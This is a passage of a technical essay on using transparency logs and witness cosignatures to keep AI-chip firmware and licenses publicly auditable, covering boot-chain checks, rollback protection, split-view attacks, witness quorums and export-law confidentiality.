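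### The ArmoredWitness boot chain

ArmoredWitness is a small network device that volunteers, called custodians, keep running as a witness for public logs. Its designers wanted people to trust the witness itself, so they applied the same kind of log to its firmware. Barisani gives the approximate size of each stage:

```
boot ROM      checks the bootloader's signature
bootloader    400 lines    checks the signatures and log proof of the operating system
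system        2,000 lines  checks the signatures and log proof of the applet
applet        2,500 lines  does the witnessing
```

To update itself, the device checks the log for a newer release and assembles a proof bundle. The operating system verifies the log's signature, the inclusion proof and the firmware's hash, in that order, before it writes anything to storage. The order matters little as long as nothing from the update runs before the last check succeeds. The device stores each bundle next to its firmware, so it can repeat the checks at every start without a network connection.

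The boot ROM does not check the log, so it would start an unlogged bootloader that has a valid signature. ArmoredWitness makes such a bootloader hard to install. Its updater cannot replace the bootloader, and its recovery software starts only after someone flips a switch on the underside of the device. Transparency.dev concludes that unlogged firmware can't start without the custodian realising that something is wrong. A data-centre operator would not want to flip switches on thousands of servers, but a chip vendor could get a similar result by permanently locking the bootloader at the factory.

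The factory is then the weak point. Transparency.dev admits that it could secretly write a version of its set-up tool that installs firmware without any of these checks. To make this detectable, it offers custodians a program that starts the device with logged recovery software, copies the three pieces of firmware from storage and looks them up in the log. The program uses recovery software because malicious firmware, if it were running, could return a clean copy in place of itself. Buyers of AI chips could do the same with a random sample of each delivery if the vendor gave them a way to read the chips' storage from outside.

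The manifest for each ArmoredWitness release lists its build settings, including the public key of the firmware log. A monitor can therefore see whether a new release would make devices trust a different log. A chip vendor should record its log's key too, because a single logged release that changes the key could hide every later release from the public.

### What happened to Android's check

Android Verified Boot checks the software on a phone when the phone starts, and Google designed an extension that would also have checked a transparency log. The manufacturer would have logged the signed metadata that describes a build, then stored the inclusion proof on the phone with the metadata. The log's public key would already have been on the phone. Google intended the code for bootloaders and for the software that installs updates. A build could carry proofs from several logs, so that a manufacturer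 didn't have to depend on a single log or jurisdiction.

The extension was less strict than ArmoredWitness. Google recommended that the phone warn its user if the check failed. The bootloader could also pass the result to the operating system. A warning might make sense for a phone whose owner has deliberately installed other software, but nobody would see it when an AI chip starts.

Android's developers later removed the extension. *Removing AFTL integration from release tools* records the deletion of the step that attached log proofs to new builds. It appears in the copy of the build code kept by OmniROM, an independent version of Android. The library and its main tool were also removed, according to *Merge "Add ramdisk_available to init_first_stage's deps"*, a change in the copy of the Verified Boot code kept by Google's Fuchsia operating system. Android's current documentation doesn't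 list the library or the tool.

None of these changes includes a stated reason. However, one of the deleted tests, in OmniROM's copy, had been disabled with the note "enable after we have a server for public", and it used the address of a development system. Perhaps Google wrote the check first and never opened the public log that the phones would have needed. If so, a chip vendor would do better to run its log for a few releases before any chip depends on it.

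Google now publishes logs for Pixel images, its own apps and parts of Android. In its 2026 announcement, it leaves the checking to users and researchers, using tools it provides, and doesn't say that phones refuse unlogged software. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, writing as a member of the team behind the announcement, argues that full binary transparency makes covert distribution infeasible, even under a secret legal order. That claim seems too strong for phones that will install an unlogged update with a valid signature.

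### Signing only what is in the log

The boot ROM in a chip already in the field may be able to check only the signature. The vendor could send an update that adds the log check to a later boot stage, but a thief with the vendor's key could sign firmware that leaves the check out. The remaining option is to ensure that nobody can get a file signed without logging it first.

An ordinary HSM doesn't do this. It prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who takes over the connected computer can have it sign anything. Möller built a prototype in October 2025 called sign-if-logged, which runs on the Tillitis TKey, a USB security device that can run small programs. It works like this:

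1. The vendor loads the program. The TKey hashes the program together with a secret unique to the device and gives the program only the result. A modified program would get a different result.
2. The vendor enters the log policy (which log, which witnesses and what quorum), the keys that may submit entries, and the type of signature. The program derives the signing key from all of these and the secret from the first step.
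3. The vendor submits the firmware to a Sigsum log in the usual way and receives a proof.
4. The vendor gives the firmware and the proof to the TKey, which verifies the proof and then signs. It can also require someone to touch the device first.

An intruder can't gain anything by loosening the policy or removing the check from the program, because either change would produce a different signing key, which the chips don't trust. The chips need no new code and don't interact with the log.

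The program is 80,500 bytes. It takes about 15 seconds to check the proof and produce an ECDSA signature, one of the two types it supports. That is fast enough for four firmware releases a year, but signing a million separate licenses would take one device 174 days. The device also has only 128 KiB of memory, so the vendor would probably have it sign a short header containing the image's hash, if the chip's format allows that.

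**All of this fails if another copy of the key exists.** Whoever has the copy can sign firmware on an ordinary computer, and the chip will accept it because the signature is valid. No log entry will appear, so monitors will not detect the firmware.

For chips already sold, the old signing key has the same effect as a copy of the new one. The TKey derives a new key instead of importing the vendor's existing one, so the chips must start trusting the new public key and stop trusting the old one. Some chips have spare key slots and can permanently revoke a key, but a chip with one key fixed in its silicon can't switch. Chips that can revoke the old key remain exposed until they receive the revocation.

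A derived key also has no backup. If the TKey breaks, the vendor loses the key, so it should set up several devices and have the chips trust all their public keys before the changeover. Copying the secret instead would defeat the purpose. To convince outsiders that it hasn't done so, the vendor could invite auditors to bring new devices, load the published program themselves and write down the public keys. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever put the secrets into the devices at the factory not to have kept copies.

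Möller suggests using the method for Intel Boot Guard and UEFI Secure Boot, two systems that check a server's software at startup. Möller says RSA signatures would help with Secure Boot keys, but the prototype can't make them yet. Generating RSA keys is complicated and slow on such a small device, though Tillitis is working on a much faster device.

### Refusing to trust a chip from a distance

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone that sends a request checks the server's software. Each server's hardware signs a report of the software it is running. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose reported software matches a release in Apple's public log can read it. Apple could still start a server with unlogged software, but iPhones wouldn't send it any data. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software image, so researchers may be inspecting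 software that has been in use for weeks.

This protects the phone's owner only if the phone carries out the check. davek argues that logging cloud software without logging the software on the device is "security theater", because a compromised phone can intercept the data or replace the cloud service. davek works on the competing system, but the point also applies to chips. If a company that rents AI chips uses a verification program or service supplied by the chip vendor, it is relying on the party it wants to check. It should instead run its own copy of an open-source verifier.

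Android's documentation describes a basic version of the check, in which a phone includes a digest of its start-up metadata in an attestation and the other party compares the digest with a list of known good systems. A public log could provide the list for Nvidia's or AMD's attestation, but the rule would need several things from the vendor.

- **A hash of everything that runs.** The report has to cover the firmware on all the chip's small processors, and its settings. AMD's SEV-SNP reports, which its server processors produce, identify the processor's own firmware by version numbers. A secret build could have the same numbers as the public one.
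- **Logged reference values.** If verifiers accepted Nvidia's reference values only from the log, an extra set issued to match a secret build would need a public entry.
- **Logged chip certificates.** The vendor certifies the key that signs each chip's reports. It could also certify a key that exists only on somebody's laptop, and the laptop could then claim to be a chip with any firmware. The vendor could log the certificates for each production run in one batch, with a count to compare with the number of chips made.
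- **A link to the connection.** The report should include a random number from the customer and the key that encrypts the connection. Otherwise a compromised chip could forward the customer's question to an honest chip and pass off the answer as its own.

The chip must also discard the connection key when its firmware changes, or an operator could pass the check and install something else afterwards.

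A customer that follows this rule can keep its data and AI models away from chips with unlogged firmware. A regulator could also require a good report before renewing a license. But neither measure would stop an owner who doesn't need the customer or the regulator from using a chip whose secret firmware ignores licenses.

### Checking that an update is the newest

Suppose version 14 fixes a security flaw in version 13 but still allows owners to go back to version 12. Someone who controls the download server could send version 13 with its genuine proof bundle to a chip running version 12. Every check would succeed, because version 13 is in the log.

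Witnesses timestamp each cosignature, stating that this was the largest version of the log they had seen at that time. They can cosign an unchanged log again with a new timestamp, so even a log that grows only four times a year can have recent cosignatures. A chip with a reliable clock can require cosignatures from the past 30 days and reject a bundle whose cosignatures are older.

A recent checkpoint isn't enough, because version 13 stays in the log forever and anyone can use the public entries to compute a new inclusion proof for it under today's checkpoint. The chip also has to check what was logged afterwards. If each product had its own firmware log, the newest release would be the last entry, at position 11 in a log of size 12. In a log that also holds monthly license batches, the bundle could include all the later entries (normally only three or four) with their proofs, so that the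 chip could confirm that none of them was firmware for product 0007.

The 30-day rule should apply only when a chip installs an update. If the chip applied it at every start, a long log outage could shut down a data centre whose operator had done nothing wrong.

Many chips have no clock they can trust, because the host sets the time and the owner controls the host. Such a chip can still store the latest time it has seen in valid cosignatures and use it as a lower bound on the current date. Once it has accepted a bundle from 15 March 2027, it can refuse anything older. It should use the earliest time among the cosignatures it needs for its quorum, so that one witness with a faulty clock can't set the stored date to 2099 and make the chip reject every genuine update. A chip that has spent a year in a warehouse will still accept a year-old bundle.

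To get the current time, the chip can generate a random number and send it to a time service it trusts. The service signs the number together with the time, so the chip can verify that the reply was signed after it generated the number. The chip can then keep time by counting its own clock cycles until it loses power. Alternatively, the vendor can put the oldest permitted firmware version in each license, as Petrie and Aarne propose, so a chip that needs a new license every month also receives the current minimum version every month.

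All these methods need memory that the owner can't set back to an earlier state. ArmoredWitness uses a protected area of its storage chip to record the highest firmware version that has started successfully, and stops if it is running an older one. If it recorded the version before a successful start, a faulty release could leave the device with no firmware it could run. But once a release has started successfully, the owner can't return to an earlier one, even if the new release turns out to be worse. Android uses a separate number that manufacturers raise as they fix security flaws, so a phone can still return to an older release with the same number.

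Ordinary flash memory doesn't prevent an attacker with physical access from restoring old data. Möller warns that someone who can back up and restore the TKey's flash chip can roll back the state that another of his prototypes keeps there. The owner of an AI chip could likewise roll back the date or version it remembers if that is stored in an unprotected flash chip on the circuit board.

### Isolated data centres and log outages

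In a data centre with no internet connection, someone can carry in the update and its proof bundle on a drive, and the chips run the same six steps.

Armory Drive already works this way. Its firmware has no network access, so the installer on the user's computer gets the proof bundle and passes it to the drive. The bundle also contains the hash of every log entry, so the drive can rebuild both the new tree and the smaller tree from its last update, and confirm that the new one only adds entries. For a log of 40 firmware releases, the hashes would take up 1,280 bytes. For a log with millions of separate licenses, a consistency proof would be better.

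If approval to bring a drive into an isolated site takes six weeks, the cosignatures on it can pass their 30-day limit before the chip checks them. The operator could fetch new cosignatures just before the drive goes in, or the vendor could set a longer limit for isolated sites. The limit should be set in the logged firmware or in a logged policy for a published class of chips, because a dishonest operator could remove a limit that operators control.

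A log outage delays only new releases and licenses. The vendor can prepare by sending licenses out early. If March's licenses reach the chips in the middle of February, a two-week outage at the end of February won't leave the chips unlicensed.

An urgent security fix is harder to delay. The vendor might want an emergency key that lets chips skip the log check, but attackers would try to steal that key, and a court could order the vendor to use it. It is safer for the vendor to submit each release to two logs, as in Android's design. If chips accept a proof from either log, an outage at one doesn't delay the fix, though monitors have to watch both. If chips require both proofs, an attacker has to get past both logs, but an outage at either one stops new releases.

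The second log also helps if the first closes for good. Old bundles remain valid, but new releases must be recorded in a log whose key the chip trusts. The vendor could add such a key through a release in the old log, but only while that log is still running. If the check is in permanent boot code, the vendor has to include the second log's key when it makes the chip.

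## Making sure chips and auditors see the same log

An inclusion proof doesn't show whether anyone else has seen the same tree, so an attacker who controls the log's key could give chosen chips proofs from a second tree that auditors never see. Cosignatures from independent witnesses make this much harder, but the protection depends on how many witnesses there are, who runs them and how many cosignatures the chips require.

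### A log with two branches

Suppose the vendor's firmware log holds twelve entries, and everyone has the checkpoint with root `R12`. An attacker who controls both the firmware key and the log's key wants to put a secret build on 500 chips. The attacker signs two different thirteenth entries, `d12` for the announced release and `x12` for the secret build, and adds each to a separate copy of the tree.

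```
                      +-- d12 -->  R13   for monitors and all other chips
d0 ... d11 -->  R12 --+
                      +-- x12 -->  X13   for the 500 chips
```

The 500 chips receive the secret build with a signed checkpoint for `X13` and a correct inclusion proof for `x12`. Even a chip that had kept `R12` would accept the new checkpoint, because `X13` extends `R12`. Monitors download the public branch and find the release they expected.

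Nobody can construct a consistency proof from one branch to the other. A chip that had stored `X13` would reject every later public checkpoint, so the attacker would have to add each new release to the secret branch. The attacker could avoid this by having the secret firmware erase the stored checkpoint.

The two checkpoints together prove that the log cheated, because a specification for the checkpoint format, *tlog checkpoint*, forbids a log to sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. But the monitors hold only one of them and the 500 chips hold only the other. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) calls this a partitioning attack and notes that in the extreme case every user of a log could see a different version.

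### What gossip can catch

Gossip is meant to bring the two checkpoints together so that they can be compared. Nordberg and colleagues describe three ways for web browsers to do this. When a website sends a browser a log's promise to include the site's certificate, the browser can save the promise and return it on a later visit, so that the website can pass it to auditors. Browsers can also leave checkpoints with websites and collect those left by other visitors. Or a browser can send all the promises and checkpoints it receives to one trusted auditor.

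All three put users' privacy at risk. A promise identifies a website, so an auditor who receives a person's promises learns which websites that person visited. A checkpoint reveals less, but a log's operator could give one browser a unique checkpoint and recognise it when it turned up elsewhere. The draft therefore has browsers share only checkpoints from the last 14 days, and only from logs that don't issue too many. Nordberg and colleagues expected the trusted auditor to be the least used of the three, because it would receive a user's complete browsing history. Their draft, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, has since expired.

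Chrome built something simpler. Stark and Thompson's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020) explains that if Chrome asked logs directly for inclusion proofs, the logs would learn which websites people visit. Instead, users who had opted in sent Google a sample of the promises they received, and Google checked that the logs had kept them. DeBlasio's *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (2021) announced a plan to extend auditing to everyone who had not turned off Chrome's Safe Browsing protection. DeBlasio's reply to Wang's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2022) explains that, under the default settings, the browser first makes a partly anonymous query. It sends Google the certificate and the website's name only if Google should have a record of the promise but doesn't.

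Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, that browsers sample one connection in 10,000 for auditing and that a browser with default settings can never send more than three full reports. The system had caught accidents, including a log that failed to meet its commitments. Lehmkuhl also calculated that a query might narrow the website a user visited to only two candidates, because most people visit the same popular sites. DeBlasio, one of the engineers, considered this a small loss of privacy but conceded that the auditing "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

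If the vendor's chips reported one installation in 10,000 and the operator showed a false branch to all million chips, auditors would receive about 100 reports. If only 500 chips saw it, the chance of even one report would be about 5%. Chips update so rarely that they could report every installation instead, although some data centres would object to revealing how many chips they have and when they update them.

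A higher reporting rate wouldn't help if the attacker controls the network. Nordberg and colleagues have browsers send their evidence repeatedly, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually lose control of the connection. That is reasonable for a laptop that moves between networks, but an AI server stays in the same building for years, and the building's operator may be working with the attacker. The secret firmware can also stop reporting, as Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn warned when they proposed Contour. A chip with no internet connection cannot gossip.

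Gossip is still worthwhile among operators who distrust the vendor. Before installing each release, cloud companies in a group could each post the checkpoint from their proof bundle on a shared page. This would take almost no effort at four releases a year, and a company with a different branch of the log would find out before its chips ran the secret build.

### Collecting the evidence in advance

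*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes CoSi, a system designed to protect against an attacker who controls the victim's internet access, the signer's key and several witnesses' keys. The signer shows each statement to a group of witnesses before releasing it. The device receives the statement with the witnesses' cosignatures and can check them without contacting anyone. To get a false statement accepted, an attacker must either corrupt enough witnesses or show the statement to an honest one.

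CoSi combines thousands of cosignatures into one. Each witness has a secret number `x` and a public key `G^x`, where `G` is a fixed public value. Computing `x` from `G^x` is infeasible on today's computers.

```
witness i picks a random v_i and sends:   V_i = G^(v_i)
the signer combines the replies:          V = V_1 × V_2 × ... × V_n

c = HASH(V || statement)
witness i returns:                        r_i = v_i − c·x_i
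the combined cosignature is:              c and r = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_n
```

The device multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get `X`, then computes `G^r × X^c`. The secret keys cancel out, leaving `V`, and the device checks that hashing `V` with the statement gives `c`. In tests, 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds, and the cosignature takes up less than 100 bytes if nearly all take part. It also records which witnesses were missing, so each device can apply its own rule about who must sign.

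Syta and colleagues acknowledge that the group of witnesses can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could fill it with fake ones. Anyone can take part in gossip, so they consider the two methods complementary.

Current logs have kept CoSi's central idea but not its combined signature. Each witness adds a separate signature to the checkpoint, which is practical for a few dozen witnesses and works with quantum-resistant methods. Witnesses also check less. Syta and colleagues wanted them to check, where possible, that each software version had only one file, or even to rebuild the file from source. A witness that checks only that a log has added entries without changing old ones can serve any log, whatever its entries contain.

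### How a witness decides whether to sign

C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, publishes the protocol that most newer witnesses use, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Suppose the vendor's log has grown from 12 entries to 16 since a witness last saw it. The log sends this request:

```
old 12
(N8-11)
(N12-15)
(N0-7)

vendor.example/firmware
16
(R16)

— vendor.example/firmware (log's signature)
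```

The first line gives the size that the witness last cosigned, and the next three are the consistency proof. The rest is the new checkpoint. The witness then does the following:

1. It looks up the log's name and public key in its own list, and checks the signature on the checkpoint.
2. It compares the old size with the one it has stored. If they differ, it refuses and returns its stored size, so that the log can prepare the right proof.
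3. It verifies the consistency proof from its stored root to the new one. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new size and root.
5. It returns a cosignature with the current time.

In the attack on the 500 chips, an honest witness that had cosigned `R13` would refuse `X13` because both trees have 13 entries but their roots differ. If the attacker first added more entries to the secret branch, the consistency proof would fail instead.

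The witness has to compare the sizes and save the new state as a single operation. Suppose it checks two requests at the same time, one for size 13 and one for size 16, both starting from 12. It saves 16 and cosigns it, then overwrites it with 13 and cosigns that. The log can now present a different fourteenth entry, and the witness will cosign a second history that conflicts with the first. Restoring a witness from an old backup could have the same effect. The vendor should therefore count a badly run witness as potentially dishonest when choosing a quorum.

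A witness that has never seen a log before accepts the first checkpoint it receives without any proof. Möller's *Meaning of a single cosignature?* suggests that the witness's signature on that checkpoint shows only that the witness can now detect a later inconsistency, and is not evidence about the log's past. A new witness therefore can't show whether an old log forked before the witness joined.

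*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines two types of cosignature. The newer type does not cover the optional extra lines that a log can add to a checkpoint, so chips should not rely on those lines.

### How many cosignatures to require

Suppose the chip lists `n` witnesses, of which `f` are dishonest, and requires `k` cosignatures. To create a split view, the attacker needs `k` cosignatures on each branch. An honest witness will sign only one branch, but a dishonest witness will sign both.

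```
cosignatures needed for two branches:    2k
cosignatures available:                  (n − f) + 2f  =  n + f
a split view is impossible if:           2k > n + f,  or  f < 2k − n
```

The chip can still accept updates if up to `n − k` witnesses are offline.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
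| 7 of 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 8 | 0 |

The popular 2-of-3 rule fails if one witness is dishonest. The attacker shows the public branch to the first honest witness and the secret branch to the second, and the dishonest witness signs both, so each branch has two cosignatures. Valsorda uses a 2-of-3 rule for his keyserver, with witnesses from Google, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad, and his own organization, Geomys, which also runs the log. A dishonest operator would therefore already control one of the three witnesses. This arrangement is acceptable in a demonstration, but a chip vendor should not copy it.

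When 7 of 9 witnesses must cosign, a split view requires at least five dishonest witnesses. If investigators later recovered the secret proof bundle from a chip, they could compare its cosignatures with those on the public branch and identify at least five witnesses that had signed both branches.

Dishonest witnesses can also stop updates by refusing to sign. `k` can be at most `n − f` if `f` dishonest witnesses are to be unable to do this, and `2k` must still exceed `n + f` to prevent a split view. Meeting both conditions requires at least `3f + 1` witnesses. Syta and colleagues give the same rule, with `2f + 1` cosignatures required. The vendor would therefore need four witnesses to withstand one dishonest witness, and ten to withstand three.

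This arithmetic assumes that witnesses fail independently. If one company owns three of them, or one court can give orders to all three, the vendor should assume all three could turn dishonest at once.

More witnesses also mean larger updates. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the quantum-resistant scheme, seven cosignatures take about 17 KB.

### Why monitors should require more than chips do

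Chips and monitors can require different numbers of cosignatures. If monitors require `m`, the attacker needs `k` on the secret branch and `m` on the public one, so a split view is impossible if `f < k + m − n`. In Valsorda's example, clients require 3 of 10 cosignatures, and he says monitors then need at least 8. The bound is 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so 8 is enough only if every witness is honest. One dishonest witness and two honest ones could sign the secret branch, while the same dishonest witness and the other seven signed the public one.

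The operator can also hide an entry without forking the log. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a log that gives chips the latest checkpoint but keeps giving monitors an old one, or lets monitors advance only slowly. The malicious entry is in the log's only tree, but monitors reach it much later, if ever. Nobody can prove afterwards that the log or a witness misbehaved, because all the checkpoints are consistent with each other.

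A monitor can guard against being shown an old checkpoint by rejecting cosignatures more than, say, a day old, because a witness that has signed the larger tree won't sign the smaller one again. But if chips require only 3 of 10 cosignatures, the operator can have three witnesses sign the larger tree and ask the other seven to re-sign the old checkpoint every day. A monitor that requires only seven cosignatures would then accept the old checkpoint as fresh, even if all ten witnesses were honest. If it required eight, at least one would have to come from a witness that had signed the larger tree.

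Monitors can require more cosignatures than chips do because they can wait. A chip may need a security fix urgently, while a monitor that is missing a cosignature can try again the next day. With nine witnesses, the vendor could have chips require five cosignatures and monitors require all nine. This withstands four dishonest witnesses, as 7 of 9 does, but chips could still update with four witnesses offline instead of two. The disadvantage is that a long outage at any witness would look like a possible attack to monitors until they found the cause.

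### Witnesses in rival states

Suppose the vendor sells chips to countries that don't trust one another, and recruits three witnesses in the United States and allied countries, three in China and three in neutral countries. Each government might be able to compel all three witnesses in its bloc.

| Chips require | Monitors require | Fewest dishonest witnesses for a split view | Can two blocs hide an update from the third? | Can one bloc stop updates? |
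|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 3 in every bloc | 2 of 3 in every bloc | 3, one in each bloc | No | Yes |

If cosignatures from any 7 of the 9 witnesses are enough, one government can't create a split view alone, but two could, because together they would control six witnesses. Any bloc could also stop all updates by withholding its three cosignatures, a power nobody intended to give it.

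An attacker needs fewer dishonest witnesses to defeat the rule that counts each bloc separately, but must have one in every bloc. A government that is sure of its own three witnesses is therefore protected even if everyone else conspires against it, which is probably what matters most to a state buying a rival's chips.

Requiring just one witness from each bloc would be much weaker. With three witnesses per bloc, the operator could show the public branch to one honest witness in each bloc and the secret branch to another, and both branches would meet the requirement. The rule works if each bloc has only one witness, or if monitors require cosignatures from all nine.

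The other blocs can hide an update from a bloc unless chips require a cosignature from at least one of its witnesses. That requirement also gives the bloc a veto, because it can stop an update by refusing to sign. Witnesses don't judge entries, so they have no technical reason to refuse a consistent checkpoint, but a government could order them to refuse.

If a bloc refuses to cosign, everyone can see that its cosignatures are missing. But because each monthly license needs a cosigned checkpoint, a bloc that refused could stop all million chips within weeks, including those in its rivals' data centres. The vendor could deliver licenses several months early, but stolen or smuggled chips would then keep working for longer. The vendor could also require cosignatures from every bloc only for firmware and policy updates, and for licenses require a set number of cosignatures from any of the blocs.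 Two blocs could then license chips without the third knowing.

Syta and colleagues suggest a fallback for device makers who worry about uncooperative witnesses. A phone could require many cosignatures for an automatic update but few or none when its owner unlocks it and starts the update by hand. This fallback would be a mistake for AI chips, because the person at the server may be an attacker, who would start the update by hand to avoid needing the cosignatures.

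A more promising way to limit the veto is to apply it only to certain chips. Only chips sold in China could require Chinese cosignatures, in addition to a minimum total number of cosignatures. China could then block updates only to those chips. But an American regulator might worry about secret updates that unlock exported chips, and want to require American cosignatures on those too. Each government would then have a veto over updates to chips in China, and the two would have to agree to this arrangement before the chips were sold.

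### The witness network in 2026

A vendor doesn't have to recruit every witness itself. The Witness Network, which Valsorda used for his keyserver, is a group of public witnesses that share lists of logs. A log operator submits the log's public key, a contact address and the expected number of requests, and participating witnesses add the log automatically. This solves a problem with an earlier network of volunteers running software called OmniWitness. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the organizers struggled to keep all the volunteers' lists and software up to date.

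Most of the witnesses on the network are not yet ready for chips in the field. Google runs a development witness, which it says nobody should rely on, and a more stable staging witness for rehearsing production. As of April 2026, Google was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness. IPng's production witness was still under construction in November 2026, with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness runs the latest development software and is likely to have bugs. An outage doesn't alert anyone by phone.

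Sigsum does have witnesses in production. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in production policy, with witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness that the three companies have the same parent. A cautious vendor would count them as one witness in the arithmetic above.

The 15 ArmoredWitness devices have custodians around the world, which makes it harder to seize or switch off many of them at once. But Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, and Transparency.dev calls the team "the reputational unit" behind it. Requiring signatures from 10 of the 15 devices would protect well against hardware failures and dishonest custodians. It would protect less against an order to TrustFabric to change the devices' software, although such a change would be visible because each device checks that its firmware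 is logged.

If the vendor counts each organization once, it has four candidates: Google, Geomys, IPng and the parent company of the three Sigsum operators. A 3-of-4 rule would withstand one dishonest organization. But none of the four is in China, and so far only the Sigsum operators run production witnesses. The vendor would have to find more witnesses, perhaps among universities, large customers and regulators. Witnessing the vendor's log would take little work, because it would need only about one request a day, and IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second.

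The specifications already recommend a quantum-resistant signature scheme, ML-DSA-44. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends it for new deployments, the witness protocol for witnesses, and *tlog checkpoint* for the log's own signature. IPng publishes both ML-DSA and Ed25519 keys for its two witnesses.

IPng also plans to change those keys every year, so a chip that spent two years in a warehouse might not recognise any of IPng's current keys. The vendor could issue a release with the new keys before the old ones expired and keep its proof bundle. An old chip could then install that release first and the current one afterwards. For the first install only, the chip would have to accept cosignatures older than the 30-day limit. It would be simpler to choose witnesses that promise to keep their keys for the life of the chip.

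The protocol has no standard way yet for monitors to get enough recent cosignatures. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* marks that part "TBD" and outlines two possibilities. A log could collect extra cosignatures in the background and publish them for monitors, or monitors could contact the witnesses directly. If only the log supplies the cosignatures, a monitor missing two can't tell whether those witnesses are offline or have signed another branch. The vendor should therefore require each witness it recruits to publish the latest checkpoint it has signed. Monitors could then compare all nine checkpoints without going through the vendor.

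## Keeping export-sensitive and commercial details confidential

If every license entry named a chip and its owner, a competitor could use the log to see who was buying the vendor's chips and how many, and a smuggler could see which chips had stopped receiving licenses. The vendor can hide these details and still prove that it logged them. But then the monitors who search the log for secret updates can't read or check those details either.

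| Detail | Who might misuse it | How long it stays sensitive | Does the chip need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds which chips | Competitors, thieves, intelligence services | Years | Only its own serial number |
| Terms of an export license | Competitors and other customers | Years | No |
| Enforcement thresholds | Smugglers who want to stay just below them | Until the rule changes | Sometimes |
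| Unpatched flaws | Attackers | Until most chips have the fix | No |
| Trade secrets in firmware | Competitors | Years | It needs the code, but the public may not |

Anything the chip doesn't need can stay out of the signed object, and therefore out of the log. An export license, which is a government's permission to ship chips, may state the buyer, the price and the intended use. The monthly license in the running example just keeps one chip working, so it needs only a serial number, a month and an allowance.

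Thresholds are harder to keep secret if the chip applies them. An owner could add a little more delay to the location check each day and note when the check starts to fail. A threshold that an official applies, such as the number of failed checks that leads to an inspection, can be kept confidential within the government.

### What US law says about export licenses

Paragraph (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section (50 U.S.C. 4820) requires the government to withhold information that it receives in connection with an export license, including the application, the decision and the license itself. The same rule covers required reports, enforcement work and information from international agreements. The Secretary of Commerce can release any of this after deciding that doing so is in the national interest.

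The text seems to impose a duty on the government. It doesn't plainly stop a company from publishing its own records, so the answer depends largely on who issues the chip licenses. If our vendor issues them on its own authority, the log contains the vendor's data. If the Commerce Department issues them under the export-control statute, each one might count as an "authorization", and a public list would probably need the Secretary's approval or a new law. A bill that required chip licenses could settle this by stating which fields are public.

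Courts read an earlier version of the rule broadly. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the department could withhold even the names of applicants, according to a later opinion on OpenJurist. The department had argued that the names, combined with other information, could reveal competitively significant facts, according to the decision on Justia. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit also upheld the department's refusal to release license data.

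A ruling under the current law is narrower. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports on a request for the documents behind the decision to put a Chinese memory-chip maker on a trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. Judge John Bates did not rule for either side, but he said BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the law, which covers only information submitted or obtained in activities similar to those it lists.

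The decision does not help with licenses, because the statute names them. It may help with policies, because a usage limit that an agency writes itself and applies to every chip of one product is not clearly something that anyone submitted or that the agency obtained.

Totals are easier to publish than individual licenses. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires an annual report to two congressional committees on license applications for blacklisted entities in certain countries. The report must name each applicant and end user, with the location, estimated value and decision. The act exempts those details from public disclosure, but not the report's aggregate statistics. BIS's *Freedom of Information Act Program* page also lists a yearly analysis of licensing by country among the records it posts. A monthly count of licensed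 chips in each country would resemble these statistics, while a list of the chips would be closer to the confidential details.

### Publishing firmware, or only its hash

Export rules may also apply to putting firmware on a public server, because sending software abroad can count as an export. eCFR's *Published*, a page of the online federal regulations, exempts unclassified software that is already public, with some exceptions.

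The exception most likely to affect AI chips concerns encryption software, since many chips encrypt data. Under BIS's posted rule, published encryption software in the main controlled category stays controlled unless the matching source code meets certain conditions. According to BIS guidance, free, public source code falls outside the rules once the publisher has sent an email notification, and so does the program compiled from it. Otherwise, under BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, making the program available for download abroad can itself be an export.

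A vendor that publishes only its compiled firmware may face more export restrictions than one that also publishes the source code. Mass-market products can qualify for fewer restrictions in another way, but companies must first meet BIS's classification requirements, and data-centre chips may not count as mass-market.

None of these rules mentions a bare hash. Nobody can recover the firmware from a 32-byte hash, so a hash seems unlikely to count as software. A log of only hashes probably raises no export question, though the vendor should ask BIS for an advisory opinion before creating a permanent public record. The vendor can keep the files in a separate archive and limit downloads to people who may already receive them.

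### Why a plain hash does not hide a serial number

A hash keeps a firmware file secret because nobody can guess several megabytes of code. Serial numbers are much easier to guess, which is also why hashing a list of targets in firmware hides so little. If serial numbers have 12 digits, there are a trillion candidates, and an attacker who tries a billion a second needs:

```
1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes
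```

One pass identifies every chip in the log, and it would take a millisecond if the vendor numbered its million chips in order. Countries and monthly allowances are even easier to identify, because each has at most a few hundred possible values.

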